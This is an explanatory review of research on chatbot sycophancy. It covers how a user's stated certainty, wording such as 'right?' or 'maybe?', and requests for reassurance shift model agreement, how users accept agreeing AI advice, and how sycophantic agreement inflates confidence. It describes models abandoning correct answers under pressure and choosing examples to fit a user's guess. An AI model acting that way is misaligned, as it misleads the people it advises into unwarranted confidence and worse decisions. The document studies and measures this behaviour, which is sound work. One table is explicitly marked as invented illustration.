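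Instructions were the only sentence type for which scores rose with each increase in certainty in every model. When the user told Mistral to "consider" that the poster was maybe, probably or certainly in the wrong, the ratios were about 1.9, 3.2 and 4.4.

Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed the pattern on debate questions. When users sounded certain, its average score was −0.35, so it answered yes less than half as often when they suggested yes as when they suggested no. Sounding surer would have made this model disagree more with a user like Ines.

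The lowest level of certainty is also a weak baseline. A model has little reason to answer "it might be true" and "it might not be true" differently, because the two are compatible, whereas "it is certainly true" and "it is certainly not true" contradict each other. Some of the rise in *S* may come from this difference in meaning rather than from extra deference to a confident person.

### Why "maybe?" can draw more agreement than "right?"

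People often add a short question to a claim, as in "This plan works, right?" *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) found that these endings produced the opposite result from most of the statements above. The study covered 45 models in its first version, in July 2026, and 106 by October, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to recent releases such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

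Parikh gave the models 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat, which job offer to take, and whether to rent or buy a home. The models had to reply with only yes or no. Parikh asked about both options in each choice to cancel out the models' own preferences. On average, the models answered yes to 48% of neutral questions such as "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% of confident versions ending in "right?" and 68% of tentative versions ending in "maybe?"

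The tentative version drew more agreement than the confident one in 103 of the 106 models, by 27 percentage points on average. If this carried over to business advice, Paul's "The plan works, maybe?" would get a yes more often than Ines's "The plan works, right?"

One reason may be that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might Luna be better?", and a model could reasonably say yes to that for both cat names. Parikh therefore also tried "I should go with Luna, maybe?", which is harder to read that way. The gap shrank to 21 points but still appeared in 103 models.

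Newer models were also more resistant to "right?" in five of the six model families that Parikh followed over time. Compared with the neutral question, adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. In the Claude family, the effect went from +7 points in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. But these figures depend heavily on the neutral question used for comparison. When the prompt named both options, the average effect of "right?" across all models was −1.4 points.

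Recent models' resistance to confident users seems to depend on how the user words the sentence, so Ines could lose it by rephrasing. Another of Parikh's tests used the prompt "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", which shows a firm commitment without using "right?" It raised agreement by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, agreed 28 points less after "right?" and 48 points more after the user had "settled".

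The gap between "maybe?" and "right?" appears to come from training after the initial stage. Parikh examined four open training pipelines whose developers publish intermediate versions. No version from before this later training had a clear gap, but all four final versions did.

The forced one-word replies limit how far these results apply to advice. A "no" could be disagreement or a refusal to choose between two matters of taste, and a chatbot giving real advice might say yes and then list serious objections.

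An unsure person could also draw more agreement by asking for reassurance. Paul might well be the one to write "I really need to know I'm not being stupid about this." Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open-weight models the same situations with different opening lines. Asking for reassurance raised agreement with statements containing unsupported assumptions by 22 percentage points. It also made models 15 points more likely to side with Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The researchers tested confident and hedged openings too. On the unsupported statements, they single out hedged and reassurance-seeking prompts as contrasting strongly with requests for an independent judgement.

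A claim of total certainty may prompt some models to check the facts. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave models a user's stated belief, such as being 80% confident of something, and asked whether the user held that belief. The right answer was always yes, even if the belief was false. For false beliefs, the five largest models stayed mostly accurate at stated confidence levels from 0% to 80%, but their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points at 100%. Errors on false claims were concentrated in replies that checked the claim instead of answering the question. The test does not measure whether models would endorse the belief.

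The four main experiments used different contrasts, which explains much of their disagreement:

| Study | Change towards greater certainty | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | "I believe" to "I am convinced" | Slightly higher |
| Seo and colleagues | "Not very sure" to "very sure" | Higher, with a smaller difference when the user is wrong |
| Bhalla and Gligorić | "Maybe" to "certainly" | Usually higher, but lower for Claude Haiku 4.5 on debate questions |
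| Parikh | "Maybe?" to "right?" | Lower in nearly every model |

Chatbots usually agree more with users who state a position than with users who ask a neutral question. Sounding more certain about that position has a smaller and less predictable effect, and can increase or decrease agreement depending on the model and the wording.

### When deferring to a sure user is reasonable

An honest chatbot would also agree more with someone like Rosa, the experienced caterer. If she says she is certain of the rent for a commercial kitchen in her city, while Paul says his figure is a guess, her certainty is evidence for her figure, as Banerjee and colleagues' main experiment suggests.

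How much a user's certainty should change a chatbot's view depends on the evidence the chatbot already has. Suppose users who sound as sure as Rosa make such a claim four times as often when it is true as when it is false. If the chatbot initially gives the claim a 50% probability, Bayes' rule raises that to 80%. If it has strong evidence against the claim and starts at 1%, the same testimony raises the probability to only about 4%. Ines's certainty should therefore add little to the chatbot's confidence that every customer will stay for a year, because so much other evidence conflicts with that assumption.

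Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate reasonable deference from sycophancy by changing who held the opinion. They asked models to estimate a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a named third person, and with the same opinion from the user. When the prompt gives no other information about either person, their opinions should be about equally useful as evidence, so an extra shift towards the user's opinion is a sign of sycophancy.

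In GPT-4o mini, a user's opinion moved the log-odds of the model's estimate by 0.398, and a third person's opinion moved them by 0.323. An estimate of 50% would rise to about 60% for the user and 58% for the third person, so most of the movement was not specific to the user. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, moved by 0.551 towards the user and slightly away from the third person. A test without the third person would have counted all of the movement in both models as sycophancy.

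Atwell and colleagues also ran a small check of certainty with Llama 3.2 3B, replacing "believes" in the prompts with either "thinks" or "is pretty sure". The total shift towards the user's opinion was 0.48 with "thinks" and 1.11 with "is pretty sure". The shift towards the third person's opinion also rose, from −0.11 to 0.25. About 0.36 of the 0.63 increase for the user therefore appeared for the third person as well, and the remaining 0.27 was specific to the user. In this one small model, greater certainty increased both ordinary deference and the part that looks like sycophancy.

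The third-person comparison could miss some real sycophancy, because a user who quotes only one person's opinion may seem to share it. A model might also give everyone's opinion too much weight, and then treating the user and the third person equally would not make its answer sensible.

To address the second weakness, Atwell and colleagues checked whether each model's estimates were consistent with one another. They asked the model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate the model should reach after seeing the evidence. If that figure is 67%, and the model's actual estimate is 67% without the user's opinion but 80% with it, the opinion has added 13 percentage points of error.

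Sycophancy can also reduce this error by accident. If the model had said only 55%, a user's opinion that pushed it to 65% would bring it closer to 67%. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophantic shifts generally increased the error when a model had overreacted to the evidence and reduced it when the model had reacted too little. A more accurate final estimate is therefore not enough to show that the model had a good reason to agree.

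Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, separated the two causes by measuring how unsure the model was before anyone disagreed with it. They put the same multiple-choice question to a model 100 times, or 50 times for GPT-5.4, and calculated the spread of its answers:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer. *H* is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. The researchers then asked the question again with fewer options, suggested a wrong alternative, and recorded whether the model switched. They call switching at *H* = 0 pure sycophancy, because the model gave up an answer it had given every time.

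| Subject | GPT-5.4, consistent answers | GPT-5.4, varying answers | Seven-model average, consistent answers | Seven-model average, varying answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |

Models switched answers more often when their earlier answers had varied, although GPT-5.4's rate hardly differed on medical diagnosis. Seo and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On geography questions that none of three reference models could answer, other models abandoned 43% of their correct answers after a wrong suggestion, compared with 11% on questions that all three could answer.

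Models' uncertainty explains only part of the problem, since they also abandoned answers they had given every time. But consistency doesn't prove knowledge, because a model may give the same wrong answer 100 times and should then accept a correction. Guo and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so their experiment could not credit a model for changing its answer when the user was right.

The study also varied how forcefully the suggestion was worded. It was neutral, began with "I believe", or was attributed to an attending physician or a panel of economists. Models generally switched answers more as the wording became more authoritative. In Mistral and Qwen models, authoritative wording raised switching even when their earlier answers were consistent, whereas in GPT-5.4 it changed only how switching rose with uncertainty. The GPT-5.4 pattern is closer to reasonable deference, because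 an expert's opinion should count for more when one's own evidence is weak.

This result can be reconciled with Seo and colleagues' finding that a user's expertise hardly mattered, because the authorities in Guo and colleagues' strongest wording were other people. Seo and colleagues also found that citing an outside expert was persuasive, while claiming to be one was not. A confident user who quotes an accountant may therefore sway a chatbot more than one who claims to be an expert.

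### From sounding certain to being confident

All of these experiments used prompts written by researchers or language models, or existing posts to which researchers had added wording. They measured how models respond to expressed certainty, not how highly users rated their own judgement. A conclusion about people like Ines also requires evidence on whether they write differently from people like Paul. No published study appears to have linked people's self-rated judgement to how they word their prompts.

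The answer could depend considerably on whether confident users assert their views more often. Suppose, for illustration, that people like Ines assert a view in 70% of their messages and people like Paul do so in 40%. If the 24-point gap that Dubois and colleagues found applied to both groups, the confident group would receive about seven points more sycophancy on average (0.3 × 24 = 7.2). If both groups asserted views equally often and differed only in writing "convinced" or "believe", there would be almost no difference.

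Confident users might even get less agreement than unsure ones. Albarracín and Mitchell found that people who felt able to defend their views took in more opposing material, so confident users might ask a chatbot for objections. Unsure users might ask for reassurance or add "maybe?", and both wordings drew more agreement. People also choose words out of politeness or habit, so their wording may not show how confident they are. Someone may write "I'm sure this is fine" because they are worried, or "Does this make sense?" because they expect a yes.

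Evidence from real conversations doesn't yet settle whether chatbots agree more with users who sound certain. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. But each conversation started from a default opening message, so users didn't need to sound certain for the slant to appear, and the experiment couldn't show whether confident people would have opened the conversation differently.

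To test this directly, researchers could first measure how people rate their own judgement and how accurate it is, then have them write to a chatbot in their own words about the same set of plans, some sound and some flawed. They could compare how often confident and less confident people asserted, hedged or asked for criticism, and how often the chatbot endorsed a flawed plan. They could then resend the same messages with only the certainty removed. If the confident group's extra endorsements disappeared, their wording would be the likely cause. If the endorsements remained, the difference would more likely come from what the group had chosen to tell the chatbot or leave out, such as how many customers cancel a subscription after the first box.

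## Whether confident users accept agreeing answers without checking

Once Ines and Paul have both had a warm answer about the meal-kit plan, it matters whether either of them checks it. There is good evidence that people in general accept AI advice more readily when it matches what they already thought. It is much less clear whether confident people do this more than others. Most research on confidence covers whether people ask for AI advice and how much of it they use, and very little covers what they do when the AI agrees with them.

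### Advice that matches one's own view

The older experiments on selective acceptance tested professionals who already had their own view, using narrow systems that gave a single recommendation. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers three short scenarios in which a mock AI advised them on fencing off the area of a crime. The advice either matched or contradicted the officers' professional intuition, and only some of it came with an explanation. Across 294 responses, officers trusted and followed the advice that matched their intuition. Explanations had no detectable effect on their trust.

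Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found the same preference among mental health professionals and psychology students. Participants judged written cases and saw a mock AI's assessment of each patient. They were more inclined to trust the AI and accept its assessment when it matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. This is one of the few findings about how people rate themselves, but it concerns reactions to disagreement, not agreement.

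Both experiments used invented cases, and neither measured whether anyone checked the advice. The task in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) was closer to real work. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with help from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half of them. To study false confirmation, Rosbach and colleagues focused on cases in which the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction.

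Experts' final estimates were closer to the AI's when their first estimates had been closer to it, ending up about 6 points away for every 10 points of initial difference. This alone doesn't show that experts accepted the AI's estimate more readily when it agreed with them, because an expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate would produce the same result. Rosbach and colleagues therefore compared how much weight experts gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's when the two were close and when they were far apart.

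| | AI within 15 points of first estimate | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence in final estimate (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |

The experts gave the AI more weight when it was close to their own mistaken view, and they felt surer of the result. But the way Rosbach and colleagues selected these cases probably exaggerates the difference. They kept only cases in which the final estimate was wrong by more than five points. When an expert followed an accurate AI estimate that was far from their own, the final estimate was right, so the case was dropped. The right-hand column therefore omits many cases in which an expert accepted a correction. The weights in the left-hand column are also hard to estimate, because it is difficult to tell which of two close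 numbers an expert followed.

With a ten-second timer, experts moved further towards the AI's answers overall, but their acceptance was slightly less strongly linked to how close those answers were to their own. People may accept whatever the AI offers when they are in a hurry, and use it to defend their first opinion when they have more time.

Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of the doctors changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these false confirmations made up two-thirds of all the errors in the experiment.

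*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) extends the pattern to moral and political beliefs. In three experiments, 804 people read about an AI that looks for unusual patterns in officials' decisions. In one story, it flagged a loan manager who was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, it flagged a judge who ruled against companies in pollution cases more often than average. Participants said whether the official should be investigated. Liberals were more willing to act on the first kind of finding than on the second, and this difference was smaller among more conservative participants.

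The difference shrank by 0.31 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.19 in the second for each standard deviation that participants stood further to the right. The second figure is shaky because its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.37, and Liu and Moore had built an expectation of about 0.3 into their statistical model, which would have pulled the estimate up. The third experiment measured people's views on gay rights and the environment directly and found the same pattern, most clearly in whether people wanted the official suspended. People's trust in the AI depended at least as much on their general attitude towards AI as on whether the verdict suited their beliefs.

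None of these participants talked with a chatbot, but people show a similar tendency with health advice. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which people gave more credit to advice from a nurse than from an AI, though whether the advice fitted their intuitions often mattered more than who gave it.

### When it is reasonable to accept agreement

Liu and Moore point out that favouring information that fits one's beliefs can be rational. Two people who reach the same answer separately are more likely to be right than either of them alone, and the same is true of a person and an AI.

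Suppose Ines gets 60% of a set of yes/no questions right, an AI gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will both be right on 48 and both be wrong on 8. When they agree, they are right 86% of the time, compared with 60% for Ines alone, so she has good reason to accept the AI's agreement.

Now suppose the AI is sycophantic and repeats her answer on a random half of the questions. It answers the other half as before.

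| Per 100 questions | Independent AI | AI that repeats her answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 54 |
| Both wrong (false confirmation) | 8 | 24 |
| They disagree | 44 | 22 |
| **Share of agreed answers that are right** | **86%** | **69%** |
| **Share of disagreements in which the AI is right** | **73%** | **73%** |

The number of false confirmations triples, and agreement becomes much weaker evidence. Disagreement is as informative as before, because the AI only disagrees when it is giving its own answer. Ines should become more suspicious of agreement and take disagreement as seriously as ever. Selective acceptance instead pushes her to trust agreement and discount disagreement.

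An agreeing answer looks the same whether the AI worked it out or copied it from the user's message, so the user needs an outside source to tell the difference.

### What confident workers say about their own thinking

The best-known survey on this subject appears reassuring. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe three times they had used it, which produced 936 usable examples. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5.

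| One point more confidence in ... | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| one's own ability to do the task without AI | +30% |
| one's own ability to evaluate the AI's output | +36% |
| the AI's ability to do the task | −50% |

A worker with a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking would have about a 65% chance with one more point of self-confidence, or about a 42% chance with one more point of confidence in the AI. If Ines is like these workers, her belief in her own business sense should make her more critical of the chatbot.

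However, users' confidence in themselves and in the AI can rise together. If Ines rates both herself and the chatbot one point higher than Paul does, the model predicts that her odds of thinking critically will be about 35% lower than his. A user who trusts her own judgement might also trust a chatbot that keeps agreeing with it. Lee and colleagues did not test whether agreement raises confidence in the AI, but if it does, that increase could cancel the benefit of self-confidence.

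The workers also reported much more than checking as critical thinking. Some did check the AI's output, such as a nurse who compared an educational pamphlet with her hospital's diabetes guidelines and a programmer who ran the code to see if it worked. Of the 319 workers, 114 described comparing answers with outside sources. But others counted setting a clear goal, rewriting a prompt or making an email sound more personal. Some judged the answer by what they already knew, which can catch an error the user doesn't share but not an answer that confirms the user's own false belief.

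Confident people may also overrate their own diligence. Suppose confident and unsure workers each check 40 answers out of 100, but the confident ones remember checking 55. A survey would then wrongly show that confident workers check more. Ines overestimated her score on the finance test, and she could also overestimate how carefully she reads. In this survey, participants rated both their own confidence and their own thinking, so a general tendency to think well of oneself would raise both ratings and create a link between them.

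Because people find it hard to observe their own thinking, Lee and colleagues asked about visible signs of it. They also gave participants examples of critical thinking before the questions. The examples helped people recognise what they had done, but may also have led them to say what they thought a conscientious worker should say.

Even if the reports are accurate, knowledge may explain the link. Rosa would be confident about a catering task and would also spot a bad answer more easily. In the survey, 58 workers described obstacles to inspecting the AI's output, such as not knowing enough about the subject. A question about confidence in a particular task will partly measure skill, so the answers are weak evidence about people who are confident but unskilled.

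### What confident people do with AI advice

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can observe what people do. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a team-building retreat. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in planning it. They could then ask for a plan ChatGPT had written in advance, and they did so for 81% of the events.

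More self-confident people were less likely to ask the AI for help, and the odds fell by about four-fifths for each additional standard deviation of self-confidence. When they did ask, they used slightly less of its help. The similarity between their plan and the AI's, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 per standard deviation.

The researchers had also secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. Participants could have restored it by comparing the plan with another source or thinking hard about what was missing. Only 15% of the plans by people who had taken the advice included the step, compared with 30% of the plans by people who had worked alone. Because participants chose whether to ask for advice, this gap could reflect differences between the two groups. Colombatto and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they randomly assigned 300 people to see an AI plan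 with three steps removed or to work alone. People who saw the incomplete plans included 18% of the removed steps, and people who worked alone included 25%.

These results come closest to a behavioural test of whether confident people check more. In the first experiment, self-confidence had no clear relationship with including the missing step, although so few people included it that a difference would have been hard to detect. In the second, more confident people included more of the missing steps whether or not they had seen the AI's plan. The harm from seeing an incomplete plan didn't measurably depend on self-confidence, though it should have been smaller for confident people if they were checking the AI more carefully. They may have included more steps because they knew more about planning events.

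This measure doesn't quite capture checking as the term is used here, since a person could restore a missing step from memory, or look at three websites and still leave it out. Participants also didn't write their own plan before seeing the AI's, so we can't tell which plans agreed with what they already had in mind.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured checking more directly. They asked 1,501 Americans to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated beforehand. They recorded how long people took and whether they clicked the link, and asked whether they had used any outside source.

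People clicked the link for 36% of statements and said they had used an outside source for 64%. They could have searched in another window, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean they exaggerated. They also took about 40% less time when the AI was certain a statement was true than when it rated the statement 50% likely, so they put in less effort when the AI seemed sure. Some of that is sensible, since a well-calibrated AI needs less checking when it is confident, but a sycophantic chatbot can sound just as sure when it is wrong.

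Although people worked less when the AI was confident, they still didn't follow it enough. On statements that the AI rated below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have scored higher by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why. In a simple model of how people combined their own information with the AI's, they gave their own a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8, where 1 is roughly the correct weight. Overrating their own information was the main reason they ignored good advice, since correcting that would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting the low weight on the AI's.

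This kind of overconfidence probably reduces accuracy more as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would judge 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself, but that people using its estimates would get 83.0% right. With GPT-4o, people working with the AI scored almost the same as the AI alone.

Not everyone who underuses AI does so out of overconfidence. In an earlier study that Agarwal and colleagues cite for comparison, professional radiologists gave their own information a weight of 0.87 and the AI's a weight of 0.26. They judged their own evidence about right but neglected the AI's. In a study that recorded only how often people followed the AI, they would look much like the overconfident amateurs, but they would need a different remedy.

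People can also underuse AI because they overestimate their own expertise. In *The Judgment Problem Behind AI*, the psychologist Matt Grawitch describes a study in which he and his colleagues gave people a lunar survival task, with AI recommendations that were sometimes good and sometimes poor. Such tasks usually involve ranking supplies by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, so hardly anyone has relevant experience. People who rated their own expertise more highly were less likely to use the AI's recommendations, but their self-rated expertise was unrelated to how well they did. Among those who chose not to attempt the task again, people who said they felt confident in their original answers rated their expertise about a point higher than the others did. The article gives no sample size or margin of error, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

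### How someone can resist correction and welcome agreement

Taken together, these experiments suggest that confident people use AI advice less. This doesn't rule out that they accept a chatbot's agreement too easily, because most measures of advice use look for changed answers, and agreement gives people nothing to change. A confident user could accept every agreeing answer without checking it and still count as someone who rarely relies on AI.

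A single way of weighing evidence can produce both behaviours. Suppose Ines initially thinks the plan is as likely to succeed as to fail. Her own research favours success by odds of 3 to 1, and an independent AI's analysis favours either success or failure by odds of 4 to 1. The table compares the correct conclusion with the one she would reach using the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, 1.6 for her own information and 0.8 for the AI's.

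| The AI's analysis | Correct chance of success | Ines's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 against the plan | 43% | 66% |
| 4 to 1 in favour of the plan | 92% | 95% |

Ines wrongly overrules the AI and goes ahead when it disagrees with her. When it agrees, she ends up close to the correct figure, and her overconfidence barely shows. If she looked things up only when she was less than 90% sure, she would check after a disagreement but not after an agreement, without deciding to treat the two differently.

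The calculation assumes that the AI reached its own conclusion. If it would have endorsed the plan whatever the facts were, its agreement provides no evidence, and the correct figure in the second row is 75%, which her own research supports. Ines would still be at 95%, so sycophancy increases her error from three points to twenty. Her low opinion of AI advice does little to protect her here, because agreement raises her estimate even when she gives it less weight.

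Lee and colleagues' finding could also fit with selective acceptance. Many of the workers' examples of critical thinking involved correcting output that clashed with their own knowledge or standards. One worker who chose music for concerts often had to override suggestions that were too American for his situation. A confident worker may often correct output this way, and truthfully report thinking critically, yet accept answers that match his own opinion without checking them.

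The existing findings are consistent with confident users checking agreeing answers less, but they don't prove it. Bashkirova and Krpan found that people who claimed expertise were more sceptical of disagreeing advice, but that doesn't imply they accept agreeing advice more readily. Agarwal and colleagues estimated one set of weights for everyone, so their results don't compare confident people with unsure ones. A person could also be demanding towards all advice, whether or not it agrees with them, and such people might well rate their own judgement highly.

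### The experiment that would test it

A direct test would need to observe checking separately for agreeing and disagreeing answers, among people whose confidence and accuracy the researchers have already measured. A literature search found no study that does all of this, although one may exist. The experiment itself would not be especially difficult to run:

1. **Measure self-rated judgement and calibration.** Participants rate their judgement in general, then answer practice questions and say how sure they are of each answer. This separates people like Ines from people like Rosa.
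2. **Record a first answer and its confidence.** Participants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, so that researchers know whether the AI agreed.
3. **Decide at random whether the AI agrees.** The chance of agreement must be the same for right and wrong first answers. Otherwise, people who are often right would get more agreement simply because they are right. The AI should also sound equally certain in both cases, since people put in less effort when it seems sure.
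4. **Log what people do next.** Participants get a search window and some reference documents, earn money for correct answers and lose a little time by looking things up. Opening and reading a source counts as checking.
5. **Record a final answer and its confidence.** This shows whether checking corrected any mistakes.

If the AI agrees at random half the time, regardless of the truth, it can't be right on more than half of the questions. Participants who check a few answers will soon notice and stop trusting it. Researchers could avoid this by mixing a few randomised questions into a longer set that the AI answers properly, and telling participants afterwards.

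The following results are invented to show how such an experiment would work. They give the share of answers that each group checks.

| Invented data | AI agrees | AI disagrees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident users | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Other users | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

Confident users check agreeing answers half as often as other users do, as the claim predicts. They also check disagreeing answers less often, so some of the gap comes from a general reluctance to check. The gap is 20 percentage points when the AI disagrees and 30 when it agrees. Both groups check less when the AI agrees, but the drop is 10 points larger for confident users.

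A study that recorded only how often users check answers overall could miss that confident users check less. Suppose confident users check 20% of the answers that agree with them and 50% of those that disagree, while other users check 40% and 60%. If the AI agreed with confident users 20% of the time and with other users 80% of the time, both groups would check 44% of all answers (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 50% for confident users, and 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% for the others). Something like this could happen outside the laboratory if chatbots agree more with unsure people, as some of the experiments on wording suggest.

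By the same numbers, sycophancy could reduce checking even if users' habits stayed the same. If an AI agrees half the time, confident users check 35% of its answers and other users check 50%. If it agrees 80% of the time, those rates fall to 26% and 44%. The drop is larger for confident users because their checking depends more on whether the AI agrees with them.

Whether less checking leads to more mistakes depends on how often each group is wrong to begin with. Suppose the AI agrees with 100 answers from each group, and confident users check 20% of them while other users check 40%. If both groups are wrong 40% of the time, confident users leave 32 mistakes unchecked and other users leave 24. If confident users are wrong only 20% of the time, like Rosa rather than Ines, they leave 16, which is fewer than the other users. A study that included both kinds of confident users but didn't measure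 accuracy might therefore find no difference.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 20% and 40% on agreeing answers, researchers would need about 80 observations in each group. For the same chance of detecting the 10-point difference in how far the groups relax, they would need about 700 in each of the four cells of the table, or 2,800 in total. They would need more if each person answered several questions, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. If a study with only 200 or 300 participants didn't find the 10-point difference, that would be very weak evidence against it.

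Even a large experiment of this kind could not rule out that something else about confident people explained the result. Researchers could address this by telling a random half of participants that they had scored well on a test of judgement, as some of the older experiments on choosing what to read did, and then seeing whether this half checked fewer of the agreeing answers. Temporary confidence from a test score may not have the same effect as a lifelong belief in one's own judgement, but a drop in checking would be the first direct evidence that feeling sure makes people accept agreement too easily.

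## What an agreeable chatbot does to a user's confidence

When a chatbot often repeats the user's own answer, its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent adviser's. A user who doesn't allow for this will gain more confidence than the agreement justifies, by an amount that depends partly on how sure they already were.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose Paul answers 100 yes/no questions about running a small business and gets 70 right. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with 56 of his right answers (80% of 70) and 6 of his wrong ones (20% of 30). So when they agree, Paul is right about 90% of the time (56 of 62).

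Suppose a chatbot replaces the adviser. It repeats Paul's answer 70% of the time and otherwise works out its own, with the same 80% accuracy. It agrees with 94% of his right answers (70% + 30% × 80%) and 76% of his wrong ones (70% + 30% × 20%). Per 100 questions, it therefore agrees with 65.8 right answers and 22.8 wrong ones, so its agreement raises Paul's chance of being right from 70% to only 74%.

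Bayes' rule gives the same results in a form that works for any starting confidence:

odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if right ÷ chance of agreement if wrong)

| How often the chatbot repeats the user's answer | Odds multiplied by | Chance that Paul is right after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.00 | 90% |
| Half the time | 1.50 | 78% |
| 70% of the time | 1.24 | 74% |
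| 90% of the time | 1.07 | 71% |
| Always | 1.00 | 70% |

Paul is well calibrated on these questions and is 70% sure of his answers, while Ines is 90% sure of hers. If both mistake a chatbot that agrees with them 70% of the time for an independent adviser, each will multiply their odds of being right by 4. Paul's odds will go from 7 to 3 to 28 to 3, and Ines's from 9 to 1 to 36 to 1.

| | Paul | Ines |
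|---|---|---|
| Confidence before | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence after | 90% | 97% |
| Rise | 20 points | 7 points |
| Actual chance of being right after agreement | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence before | 0 points | 20 points |
| Overconfidence after | 16 points | 23 points |

Paul and Ines gave the same evidence the same weight, but it moved Paul by 20 points and Ines by 7. Ines ends up further from the truth, but most of her error was there before she used the chatbot, while the chatbot caused all of Paul's.

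The smaller rise in confidence can still matter more if it changes a decision. If Ines and Paul would each invest their savings only when at least 95% sure, the chatbot's agreement changes Ines's decision but not Paul's. If 80% is enough for them, it changes only Paul's, because Ines would have invested anyway.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Chatbots also support users by giving them examples and facts. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) modelled a user trying to work out a rule. The user sees some initial evidence, picks a hypothesis and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with an example of how the world really works, and enough of these would lead the user to the truth, or to the closest available hypothesis. A sycophantic chatbot replies with an example of what the world would look like if the user were right.

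Suppose a user thinks rules A and B are equally likely. Even numbers turn up 80% of the time under A and 20% of the time under B. If she guesses A, the chatbot draws its example as if A were true. She then has an 80% chance of seeing an even number, which makes her 80% sure of A, and a 20% chance of seeing an odd number, which makes her 20% sure of A. On average she ends up 68% sure of A. If she guesses B instead, she ends up, on average, 68% sure of B.

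Her belief in A, averaged over both guesses, is still 50% whichever rule is true. Batista and Griffiths proved that this holds in general. Such users learn nothing on average, but any one user who keeps the same guess grows surer of it as she sees more examples. This happens even without confirmation bias, as long as she assumes that the chatbot picks its examples fairly.

The proof assumes that people guess in proportion to their beliefs, so someone who is 70% sure of A guesses A 70% of the time. If people always guessed the option they thought most likely, average belief in the favoured options would rise. A group that initially favoured a wrong rule would then move further from the truth.

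To test the model, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. GPT-5.1 supplied the second and third sequences. If someone had guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14.

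| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Left to GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants with the ordinary chatbot found the rule about one-fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and they became slightly more confident in their guesses. The harm seems to come more from the choice of examples than from praise. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was told to validate participants enthusiastically but not which sequences to choose, 11.8% found the rule.

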